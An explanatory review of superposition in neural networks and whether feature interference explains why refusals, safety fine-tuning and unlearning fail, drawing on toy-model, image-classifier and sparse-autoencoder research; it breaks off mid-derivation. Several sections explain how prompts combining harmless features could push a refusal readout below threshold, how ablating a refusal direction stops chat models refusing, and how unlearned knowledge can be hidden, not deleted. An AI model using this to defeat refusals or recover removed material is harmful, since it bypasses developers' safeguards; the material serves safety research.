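# Superposition in language models and the robustness of post-trained behaviour

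## What are superposition and post-training, and how might one weaken the other?

Superposition occurs when a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this request is harmful". The network fits them in by using directions that are not at right angles to one another, so the features partly overlap. Post-training is further training after a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. Developers use it to make the model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or stop reproducing particular material.

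Post-trained behaviour often breaks. An oddly worded prompt can bypass a refusal, further training on another subject can weaken it, and material that a developer tried to erase can reappear. Superposition is one possible explanation, since a refusal depends on directions inside the network that other features may overlap with. A simpler explanation is that the training never covered the cases that fail.

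### Features as directions

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activations. The length of this list, $d$, is the layer's dimension. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives a typical range of 768 to 8,192 for $d$. A list of $d$ numbers can also be pictured as an arrow in $d$-dimensional space, and the theory of superposition relies on this geometric picture.

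Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in that space. Whether a text is a question, whether its sentiment is positive and whether it is about dogs are examples from Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Writing $h$ for the activations, the hypothesis is that

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, an arrow of length one, and $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. If the text does not have the property, $a_i$ is zero.

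Researchers can read many features off a model's activations with a probe, a simple predictor trained to detect them. Pushing the activations along a feature's direction also changes the output. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, take this as a sign that the network uses the direction in its computation. The hypothesis that each feature corresponds to one direction is still an approximation. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from a looser version in which a single feature can take up several dimensions, and the field has no agreed definition of a feature.

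### Why features can outnumber dimensions

In a space of $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ directions can all be at right angles to one another, but many more can be nearly at right angles. The usual measure of overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at a right angle, 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. A cosine of 0.1, for example, corresponds to about 84 degrees. The maximum number of directions whose overlaps all stay below some small fixed value grows exponentially with $d$.

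*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) is the best-known statement of the idea that neural networks use this geometry. Its superposition hypothesis is that a network represents features as almost-orthogonal directions, and so behaves like a noisy copy of a much larger network with a separate neuron for every feature. This works because features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. A recipe for onion soup, for example, rarely mentions chess openings or maritime law. Features that are rarely active at the same time can share space.

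In the extreme case, two features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. A value of +1 represents the first feature, −1 the second, and 0 neither. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because they cancel out.

Superposition in real models is easier to show at the output, where it nearly follows from counting, than in the middle layers. Stevinson and colleagues cite Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, which has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens. The final layer needs a direction for scoring each token, so it has more than thirty times as many directions as dimensions. Nobody has a comparable list of the features in the middle layers, such as harmfulness, so we can't count them in the same way.

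### Interference

To read feature $j$, a later layer can take the inner product of the activations with $v_j$, which measures how far $h$ extends in that direction. Substituting the sum above, and using the fact that $v_j \cdot v_j = 1$, gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The second is interference, the sum of every other active feature's activation multiplied by its cosine with $v_j$. Each of these features raises the readout if its cosine is positive and lowers it if its cosine is negative. The interference would be zero if all the directions were at right angles.

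Suppose, for example, that a model refuses a request when the readout along its refusal direction exceeds 0.5, and that a certain harmful request activates the refusal feature at 1. Fifty other features, all unrelated to harm, each have a cosine of −0.1 with the refusal direction. An ordinary wording of the request activates three of them at 0.2. Each contributes 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.02, so the readout falls to 0.94 and the model still refuses. A different wording activates all fifty at 0.2, which lowers the readout by 1.0, to zero. The model then complies, even though the request is just as harmful and the refusal feature is just as active. None of the fifty features is unusually strong, but it is unusual for all of them to be active at once.

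The total depends on the signs of the cosines as much as on their number. If the fifty cosines were a random mixture of +0.1 and −0.1, most of the contributions would cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.14 in either direction (0.02 times the square root of 50). The total grows in proportion to the number of active features, $k$, when the overlaps all have the same sign, but only with the square root of $k$ when the signs are random.

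Two mathematical results show how this difference affects the number of dimensions a network needs. Garg and colleagues required a linear readout to stay accurate for every possible set of $k$ active features out of $m$. They proved that a dimension on the order of $k^2 \log m$ is enough, and that nearly as many dimensions are necessary. Because the bound depends on $m$ only through its logarithm, the number of features can still be exponential in the dimension. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, required only that the readout be accurate with high probability for one fixed set of active features, and a dimension on the order of $k \log m is enough for this. Ignoring constants, the worst-case guarantee needs about $k$ times as many dimensions, or twenty times as many when twenty features are active.

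Vompa's less demanding guarantee assumes that feature directions are random and that the strengths of active features do not depend on those directions. Someone who searches for a prompt that defeats a refusal violates that assumption, because the search favors features according to how they overlap with the refusal direction. In this sense, sparsity protects ordinary inputs but not those an attacker chooses. Stevinson and colleagues similarly note that most activations are zero on natural inputs, but an adversary can combine features in ways that natural data never does. The attacker still has to find actual text that activates all fifty features together, and the geometry does not ensure that such text exists.

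Thresholds also protect ordinary inputs. Many networks apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and Elhage and colleagues noted that adding a slightly negative constant (a bias) beforehand lets the ReLU remove small positive interference as well. A feature that is absent but reads 0.06 because of its neighbours then counts as absent. This prevents false alarms but doesn't help when a feature is present and its readout is falling, as in the refusal example. The only protection there is the margin between the readout and the threshold, which is 0.5, and twenty-five of the fifty features are enough to use it up.

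The formula also simplifies by using the same direction to write a feature and to read it. Garg and colleagues separate the two. In their example, the directions for writing a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature overlap, but a network can read both without error because the direction for reading each feature is at right angles to the direction for writing the other. Overlap between writing directions therefore does not prove that features interfere. But once features outnumber dimensions, no choice of reading directions can remove the interference for all of them at once.

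### Polysemantic neurons and entanglement

Superposition is one explanation for polysemanticity, the observation that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, though writers often treat the two as the same. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (Lawrence Chan, 2024) lists three other explanations. The features may be at right angles to one another but not aligned with individual neurons, so that each neuron responds partly to several features. The network may represent some features non-linearly. Or it may store information in a dense code that does not break down into features. One of Chan's examples is a small network that multiplies two numbers, $x$ and $y$, using the squares of $x+y$ and $x-y$. A neuron in it can respond to large values of either number and so look polysemantic, although the problem has only two dimensions and the network has plenty of room to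 represent both.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) point out in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that a neuron may respond to both lenders and riversides because the word "bank" can mean either. In such cases, the overlap comes from the vocabulary, not from a shortage of dimensions.

Entanglement is a broader term than superposition. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) defines it as the sharing of representations, processing pathways or parameters between two domains of knowledge. Two domains can share these because of superposition or because they have content in common. Medicine and weapons research, for example, both draw on knowledge of how toxins act on the body, and a network with unlimited dimensions might still store that knowledge only once.

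Some work on unlearning blurs this distinction. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) counts two entities, such as two people, as superposed when their internal representations align beyond a threshold in at least one layer. This definition makes the degree of superposition easy to measure for each pair. But it also includes pairs whose representations align because the entities are alike, so a high score is evidence of entanglement and only possibly of superposition in the strict sense.

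### Sparse autoencoders

The main tool for finding feature directions in a real model is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on another model's activations while leaving that model unchanged. The SAE takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a longer list of numbers, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b)$, then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of learned directions, $x' = \sum_i z_i d_i$ (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, 2025). Training minimizes $\|x - x'\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes using many directions at once, so the SAE learns to describe each activation vector with only a few of its many directions. Researchers find out what a direction represents by looking at the inputs on which it is most active, or by changing its strength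 and observing the output (*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, 2026).

SAEs have extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model with far fewer dimensions than that, and Guha treats this as direct evidence of superposition. The evidence is weaker than it looks because researchers choose how many directions an SAE learns, and an SAE can spread one concept over several of them (feature splitting). In feature absorption, a related fault, a direction seems to track a concept but fails to activate on arbitrary exceptions, where another direction activates instead. *DECODE* (2026) warns that faulty splits are hard to notice because each direction looks clean when examined alone, and *C$^{2}$R* (2026) names both faults as threats to the reliability of SAE features. Vompa argues that a standard SAE may also undercount features by missing those packed too densely for a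 linear readout. SAEs are still widely used, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them a valuable tool in June 2026, but the features they find are best treated as an estimate of those in the model.

### Post-training

A language model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge but does not make it a helpful or careful assistant. Post-training follows, usually in several steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers these steps in order: instruction tuning, reward models, reinforcement learning and more direct methods.

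Instruction tuning trains the model on instructions paired with example answers. Safety fine-tuning can work the same way, with harmful requests as the instructions and refusals as the answers. The model learns to imitate the answers, so its behaviour after training depends heavily on which requests the examples include. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions uneven data and a limited ability to capture finer human preferences as weaknesses of purely supervised training.

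Preference training uses comparisons between answers instead of example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The reward model then scores answers that the language model generates, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and reinforcement learning. According to the overview *Large Language Models* (2026), it trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

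*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes the aim of unlearning as removing the effects of chosen training data or knowledge without training a new model from scratch. The developer specifies a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, on which performance should stay the same. One common approach raises the model's prediction error on the forget set while keeping the error low on the retain set. Another, representation misdirection (RMU), steers the model's activations towards random directions on text from the forget set and tries to keep them unchanged on text from the retain set.

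All of these methods adjust weights that the model also uses for other things, and none of the training objectives described here includes a term that limits the overlap between a refusal direction and nearby feature directions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fine-tuning shifts the activations on some inputs by 1 along the direction of a target feature. The interference formula then implies that the readout of any feature with a cosine of 0.3 to that direction rises by 0.3, even if no training example involved that feature. Further training may correct this side effect, but only if the training data happen to penalize it.

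### Four kinds of robustness and three claims

Robustness here means how well a post-trained behaviour survives four kinds of pressure. Unusual inputs include rare languages, odd formats and jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get round a refusal. Later fine-tuning is any further training, whether or not it is intended to weaken the behaviour. Edits to activations change $h$ directly while the model is running, so they require access to its internals. Relearning is an attempt to bring back what unlearning removed, for instance by training on a small part of the forget set.

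A model can do well against one of these and badly against another. The International AI Safety Report (2025) found that training against malicious attacks kept improving during 2025, with falling success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. This is progress on unusual inputs, but it is little evidence that trained behaviour would survive if someone downloaded the weights and continued the training.

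The superposition account of these failures comes down to three claims:

1. Inputs can exploit interference, so that a prompt activating the right mixture of harmless features pushes a refusal readout below its threshold, much as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues became easier to attack as superposition formed.
2. Training one feature can move its neighbours, which would let fine-tuning on a narrow subject strengthen or weaken features that the data never mention, and might account for emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that sometimes follows such training.
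3. Removing one feature can damage others that share its direction, or can merely hide the feature, leaving the output silent while the information stays in the network.

A rival explanation for each claim is that training never taught the model the intended rule for that input, whatever the feature geometry. This may be called a failure of learning. Suppose that every harmful request in the safety data is in English. The model may learn to refuse harmful requests only in English, and then answer the same request in Zulu. Giving every feature its own dimension would not help, because the model never learned the rule that the developers intended. Stevinson and colleagues, who argue for the superposition account for image classifiers, describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, which leaves room for failures of this sort.

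The refusal feature's own activation, $a_j$ in the readout formula, is low in a failure of learning, whereas in a failure from interference it is high but the sum over the other features cancels it. Both failures can produce the same readout and the same reply to the user, so telling them apart requires measuring $a_j$ without picking up the interference. This is simple in a toy network whose features the experimenter has defined, but much harder in a language model.

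## Does superposition make small networks and image classifiers easier to attack?

In a toy network, the experimenter defines the features and can measure exactly how much their directions overlap. The best evidence that interference causes failures therefore comes from toy networks, and from image classifiers that researchers have modified to resemble them. None of the experiments in this section involves a language model.

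The experiments use adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a network gets them wrong, although the right answer hasn't changed. Typically, a classifier labels a photograph of a truck as a car after someone alters it too faintly to see. Researchers limit the size of the change, often measured by its length as a vector (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and call a network vulnerable if small changes make it perform much worse. The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on these inputs with the correct answers.

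### The first toy networks

Elhage and colleagues hypothesized that superposition causes this weakness. Their network compresses a list of feature values $x$ to a shorter list $h = Wx$ and is trained to rebuild the original as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. If we ignore the bias and the ReLU, the rebuilt value of the first feature is the inner product of $x$ with the first row of $W^\top W$. Without superposition, that row is $(1, 0, 0, 0, \dots)$, so only the feature's own value matters. With superposition, it is more like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \dots)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small overlap with another feature. An attacker can raise the inputs with positive entries and lower those with negative entries so that the small effects add up.

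Suppose 100 features have directions of length one, spread evenly over 20 dimensions. The squared entries in each row then add up to 100/20 = 5, of which the feature's own entry contributes 1 and the other 99 contribute 4. An attacker who leaves the feature itself alone and makes a change of length $r$ across the other 99 can therefore shift its rebuilt value by up to $r\sqrt{4} = 2r$. Without superposition, this attack would not shift it at all. A random change of the same length would typically shift it by only about $0.2r$, which is why ordinary noise does little harm.

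Elhage and colleagues capped attacks at a tenth of the average input length. They first searched for attacks with gradient descent, but when features are very sparse, the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time, which leaves the network's error with no slope to follow. They instead calculated the best attack on each feature from $W^\top W$ and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data would not necessarily help, because superposition can be the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data.

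They were cautious about real networks, since there are good explanations of adversarial examples that do not involve superposition. But they listed three predictions of a strong version of the hypothesis. Robust networks should perform worse, because they have to give up features, and they should be easier to interpret. Attacks should also transfer between networks that have learned a similar arrangement of features. In a brief trial, adversarial training reduced superposition in their toy networks, but eliminating it took attacks as large as 80% of the input length.

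### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tests the hypothesis on a network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units. Gorton and Lewis could not set the amount of superposition directly, so they varied how sparse the features were. They trained 30 networks on data ranging from every feature being present in every input to each being present a tenth of the time. Networks trained on sparser data represent more features. To measure this, Gorton and Lewis added up the squared lengths of all the feature directions and divided by the number of dimensions. A represented feature has a length of about one and an ignored feature has a length near zero, so the result is roughly the number of represented features per dimension.

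Vulnerability rose with superposition, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used. A stronger attack, which adds a little noise and then takes one step along the gradient, produced the same trend except for a pronounced dip where features pair off in opposite directions, two to a dimension. Gorton and Lewis did not explain the dip, but one likely reason is that each feature then overlaps with only one other, and the overlap is negative. If the feature is absent, the ReLU completely removes negative interference, and an attacker has no other overlapping features to exploit.

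One difficulty with this design is that changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for an attack to pass through. They also ran the experiment in the other direction by training new networks at the same sparsity levels on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks ended up with fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

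The robust networks were often even harder to attack than expected from their level of superposition. Adversarial training must therefore do more than lower the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others, which would also fit the dip.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) reproduced the fall in superposition under adversarial training in the same toy network, over a narrower range of sparsity, and found that the adversarially trained networks had dropped more features. Elimadi then built a dataset with 30 strong features, which had high values, and 70 weak ones, which had low values. The strong features stood for robust patterns, and the weak ones for fragile patterns that help on clean data but can be wiped out by a small change. At every sparsity level tested, the adversarially trained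 network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

The clean result depends a good deal on the chosen settings. The experiment scaled strong features by 6 and weak ones by 0.2, and allowed attacks of up to a tenth of the average input length. That limit is roughly five to seven times the largest value a weak feature can take, so a network gains little by keeping weak features. The experiment still shows how robustness and superposition can fall together without one causing the other. The network drops features because an attacker can easily overwrite them, which leaves more room for the rest.

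Gorton and Lewis also studied a real classifier, ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers. They used versions that other researchers had adversarially trained on the ImageNet photo collection at several strengths. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so Gorton and Lewis estimated superposition indirectly by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on its activations. The more robust the network, the more accurately an SAE could reconstruct those activations with a fixed number of active directions. They reason that a network with more features in superposition should be harder for an SAE to reconstruct, and say they know of no other change that would produce the same result.

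One possible confound is that adversarial training concentrates the activations in fewer dimensions, which could make them easier for an SAE to rebuild whether or not the features overlapped less. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that untested confounds limit what we can infer from this proxy about feature counts and interference.

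Gorton and Lewis also counted how many SAE directions became active on attacked images. In the last stage of the network, a strong multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. A single-step attack raised it only to 128. An SAE trained on ordinary images might also activate more directions on any sufficiently unusual image, so the increase under the stronger attack is weak evidence at most for this explanation.

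### Predicting the attack from the geometry

Stevinson and colleagues asked whether, if attackers exploit interference, we can predict their attacks from the feature directions. In their toy classification task, each input contains several numbers for each class, and the correct answer is the class whose numbers have the largest total. The network compresses the input through a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than classes, then computes a score for each class. Because the correct answer can be recalculated after any change to the input, an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one.

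The best attack follows from a short derivation. Let $W_e$ be the matrix that maps the input to the bottleneck, so that $h = W_e x$, and let $w_c$ be the direction along which the network reads the score of class $c$, so that $z_c = w_c \cdot h$. To turn an input of class $j$ into an apparent member of class $k$, the attacker has to raise $z_k - z_j$. Adding a change $\delta$ to the input shifts the bottleneck by $W_e\delta$, which raises that difference by

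$$(w_k - w_j)^\top W_e\,\delta$$

This is the inner product of $\delta$ with the vector $W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$. If the length of $\delta$ cannot exceed $r$, the inner product is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so the best change is

$$\delta^* = r\,\frac{W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)}{\lVert W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)\rVert}$$

The best attack therefore changes each input number in proportion to $v_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)$, where $v_i$ is the direction along which the network writes that number into the bottleneck. The trained networks wrote the evidence for a class along nearly the same direction they used to read its score. The best attack changes only the evidence for classes $j$ and $k$ if all the class directions are at right angles, but it can also change the evidence for classes unrelated to the decision if the directions overlap.

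Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions. In one network, class 1 points along (1, 0), class 2 along (0, 1), and class 3 halfway between them, along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. An attack that turns class 1 into class 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3, because $v_3 \cdot (v_2 - v_1) = 0$. In a second network, class 3 points along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ instead. The same product is then $-\sqrt{2}$, so the attack strongly suppresses the evidence for class 3. Both networks represent three classes in two dimensions, but their best attacks are different.

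The formula closely matched the attacks found by projected gradient descent, a search method that repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the network's error and pulls it back whenever the total change gets too large. The cosine between the predicted attacks and the ones it found was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with zero for random directions. Adding a ReLU and a bias at the output hardly changed the match. Two search methods that do not use gradients also found attacks that resembled the prediction, though less closely, with cosines of 0.79 and 0.55 in the largest network.

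This agreement is weak evidence for superposition. In a linear network, $W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$ is exactly the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so a gradient-based method should end up close to it whether or not any features overlap. Shi and colleagues also point out that the formula does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability. Experiments in which the overlap changes provide stronger evidence.

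In the first of these, Stevinson and colleagues made the bottleneck as wide as the number of classes. The network then learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. This was almost bound to happen in this task, because a network with a wide enough bottleneck can compute the totals exactly, so an attack can change its answer only by changing the correct answer too. The result still shows that compression caused the errors, since nothing else about the task had changed.

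They also varied the number of classes per dimension at two bottleneck widths and measured how often the network was still right after an attack:

| Bottleneck width | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy falls steadily along each row. Moving along a row also adds classes, which could make the task easier to attack for reasons unrelated to overlap. But the network with 10 classes in 5 dimensions got 87.2% right, while the one with 8 classes in 2 dimensions got only 11.1%, so crowding matters more here than the number of classes. Crowding isn't the only factor, because among equally crowded networks with more than one class per dimension, the wider ones always did better.

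In another control, Stevinson and colleagues trained a single network with one class direction held at right angles to all the others, and left the rest to overlap. Attacks between the overlapping classes did not change the inputs of the isolated class, as the formula requires, because $v_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)$ is zero for that class. A difference in overall capacity cannot explain this result, because the comparison is between classes in the same network.

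The same geometry can explain why an attack built for one network often works on another. If one network's arrangement of features is a rotated copy of another's, every inner product in the formula is the same, and so is the best attack. To test this, Stevinson and colleagues varied how often evidence for different classes appeared in the same input. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting points learned different arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes occurred in pairs, the arrangements were partly alike and 33% transferred. When all the classes followed one cyclic pattern, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. This supports the last prediction on Elhage and colleagues' list, at least in networks this small.

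### Image classifiers

Image classifiers process pixels through many non-linear layers, and nobody knows the features those layers compute, so Stevinson and colleagues studied only the last step. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, and inserted a bottleneck just before the class scores, where the class directions can be read directly from the weights. Their main dataset, CIFAR-10, consists of small photographs in ten classes, and the bottleneck had 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions.

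For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the changed pixels pushed the image towards every class and compared this with the push expected from interference in the last layer, $w_c \cdot (w_k - w_j)$ for each class $c$. They left out the original and target classes, because the measured and expected pushes would automatically agree for those two. In one example, an attack that made a truck look like a car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, as expected from the angles between the class directions.

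| Bottleneck dimensions | Correlation with predicted interference | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with blur, noise and similar damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.16 as the bottleneck widened and the class directions spread apart. Two other types of image network showed the same trend on CIFAR-10, with correlations falling from 0.80 to 0.33 and from 0.70 to 0.15. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the vision transformer's correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.34. Part of the trend follows from the geometry. In two dimensions, there are few directions in which an attack can move an image from one class to another, so its effect on the other classes is predictable. When ten class directions are almost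 at right angles in ten dimensions, there is hardly any interference left to correlate with.

The fourth column of the table matters more for vulnerability, and it barely changes. Attacks reduced accuracy to between 11.5% and 13.8% at every width, and the network with the tightest bottleneck kept a larger share of its clean accuracy than the one with the widest. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that compression does not simply make a network weaker at everything, since accuracy under attack should then have fallen along with accuracy on blurred and noisy images. Adding superposition to the last layer therefore changed which classes an attack disturbed along the way, but it did not make these classifiers easier to attack. The attack may have been too strong for a difference to show, since it left the network with the widest bottleneck almost as inaccurate as the others,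 so a weaker attack would be a better test.

A bottleneck just before the output is artificial, so Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers without one. They varied weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's weights small and tends to make it use fewer of its dimensions. The layer had 384 dimensions, but 29 accounted for 95% of the variation in its activations at the weakest weight decay, and only 6 were needed at the strongest. As weight decay increased, the correlation between the attacks and predicted interference rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A network can therefore pack its class directions into a few dimensions even when many more are available. As with the bottleneck, these correlations measure the shape of the attacks, not how often they succeed.

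Using fewer dimensions could also make a network fragile for another reason. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) derives a limit on robustness which implies that compressible networks develop a small set of highly sensitive directions, and reports that attacks exploit these directions across several architectures and datasets. On that account, the sensitive directions make a network fragile whether or not its features overlap. Stevinson and colleagues regard their own account as a refinement of this one, in which compression determines how many dimensions features have to share, and the angles between features then determine which attacks work, as in the example with three classes. Varying weight decay does not easily separate the two accounts, because it changes both the number of dimensions in use and how much features overlap.

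The arrangement of classes also depends on how well the network has learned the task. The small vision transformers consistently placed similar classes, such as cats and dogs, close together across training runs. Stevinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with a transformer that was pretrained on 14 million images and nearly perfect on CIFAR-10. Its class directions were evenly spaced, in an order that varied between runs. If attacks transfer because networks share the same geometry in the last layer, they should transfer less well between networks of this kind.

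### Counting features after adversarial training

If superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack, then training a network to resist attacks should reduce its superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction on a range of image classifiers and found that it often fails.

They needed a measure of superposition that works when the true features are unknown. They train an SAE on a layer and calculate the share $p_i$ of the total activation that each SAE direction accounts for. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, which they divide by the number of neurons $N$:

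$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

If four directions each account for a quarter of the activation, $F$ is 4. If one accounts for 97% and the other three for 1% each, $F$ is only about 1.2, because the layer rarely uses the other three. A value of $\psi$ above 1 means the layer uses more effective features than it has neurons, which is how Bereska and colleagues define superposition. They checked the measure on 100 toy networks that represented 20 features with 5 neurons. The SAE estimate correlated at 0.94 with the value calculated directly from the weights.

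They then applied adversarial training of increasing strength to networks of many sizes. The tasks ranged from distinguishing two kinds of image to sorting handwritten digits, clothing or small photographs into ten classes. With two classes, the effective number of features rose to as much as twice its starting value, but with ten it fell by up to 60%, mostly in the early layers. With three classes, mild adversarial training tended to raise the number and stronger training tended to lower it.

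Network size also mattered. Networks with a single hidden layer of 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, the early layers lost up to half of their features and the late layers had up to four times as many as before. When Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its width, the growth in the late layers disappeared. They describe an abundance regime, in which networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, and a scarcity regime, in which networks without it become robust by dropping them.

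These counts depend on the quality of the SAEs, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using them to compare networks, not as literal numbers of features. Some results are unexplained, such as why some networks had fewer features with two classes than with three. The trends also combine measurements on clean and attacked images. Gorton and Lewis found that attacked images can activate many more SAE directions, so some of the growth might come from the images and not from a change in what the network represents. Still, the whole pattern would be hard to explain away, because the same method found large increases in some networks and large decreases in others.

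### How both findings can hold

The experiments that found less superposition after adversarial training used networks with little capacity for the number of features they had to represent. Gorton and Lewis's toy networks had five features for every hidden unit, and their ResNet18 had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Bereska and colleagues trained their ResNet18 on only ten classes. Superposition fell in the first ResNet18 and rose in the late layers of the second, as would be expected if the first was in the scarcity regime and the second in the abundance regime. However, the two groups measured superposition differently, and nobody has applied both measures to the same networks.

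More features need not mean more interference, either. $F$ depends on how evenly a layer uses its features, not on the angles between them. Bereska and colleagues report changes relative to each network's starting point, so a doubling could take a layer from 0.3 to 0.6 effective features per neuron, which by their definition is not superposition. Even above 1, a wide layer might add features along directions that barely overlap with those an attacker targets. The formula for the best attack depends on particular inner products, and the dip in Gorton and Lewis's results shows that vulnerability can fall while the number of features per dimension rises. Bereska and colleagues' result does rule out the simple rule that a more robust network always represents fewer features. It also counts against the idea, which both Elhage and colleagues and Gorton and Lewis raise, that a network must give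 up capacity to become robust.

Stevinson and colleagues showed that superposition is sufficient for attacks to succeed in their toy task. Attacks worked once they added enough overlap and stopped working when they removed it. If superposition were also necessary, a network without it would be safe, but results from image classifiers suggest otherwise. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the vision transformer's class directions were close to right angles, but attacks still cut its accuracy from 89.1% to 13.8%. Overlap in earlier layers might be responsible, but so might a failure of learning, in which the model relies on patterns in the training images that help on ordinary photographs and are easy to disturb.

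If vulnerability has several causes, adversarial training can make a network more robust by removing any of them, and superposition could increase or decrease as a result. Stevinson and colleagues similarly argue that attackers use whichever weakness requires the smallest change. They expect interference to be the main weakness in networks that are short of capacity and possibly a minor one elsewhere. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the controlled examples connect shared directions to vulnerability, but that how common the mechanism is in ordinary deep networks remains unresolved.

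## Does interference explain why refusals fail on unusual prompts?

The evidence about interference is much weaker for language models than for toy networks. Researchers have measured how far the refusal readout falls when a prompt gets past a refusal, but few experiments show whether interference caused the fall.

If interference causes these failures, the refusal feature should still be active on a failing prompt, but many other active features that each overlap slightly with its direction should lower the readout. Researchers should also be able to predict which prompts fail from the angles between the features. Prompts that make refusals fail in one model should also do so in others with a similar arrangement of features, as Stevinson and colleagues found for attacks on toy networks.

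### From images to text

The results from image classifiers don't carry over directly to prompts. An attacker can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, and so can shift the input in almost any direction that the geometry makes effective. To change a prompt, the attacker has to choose whole tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own meaning, so the attack that would work best in theory may be impossible to write as text.

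Depth is another obstacle. The formula for the best attack on a toy network relies on a single matrix that maps the input to the bottleneck. A language model has dozens of non-linear layers between the prompt and the refusal, any of which can add or remove interference. Unlike the class directions of an image classifier, the refusal direction is also not labelled in the weights, so researchers have to estimate it from activations.

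### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) estimated the refusal direction in the standard way, by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. Removing this direction from the activations made chat models stop refusing many harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

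The estimate is not necessarily the direction of a single feature. If the activations are a sum of features, $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, the difference between the two averages is

$$r = \sum_i \left(\bar a_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\right) v_i$$

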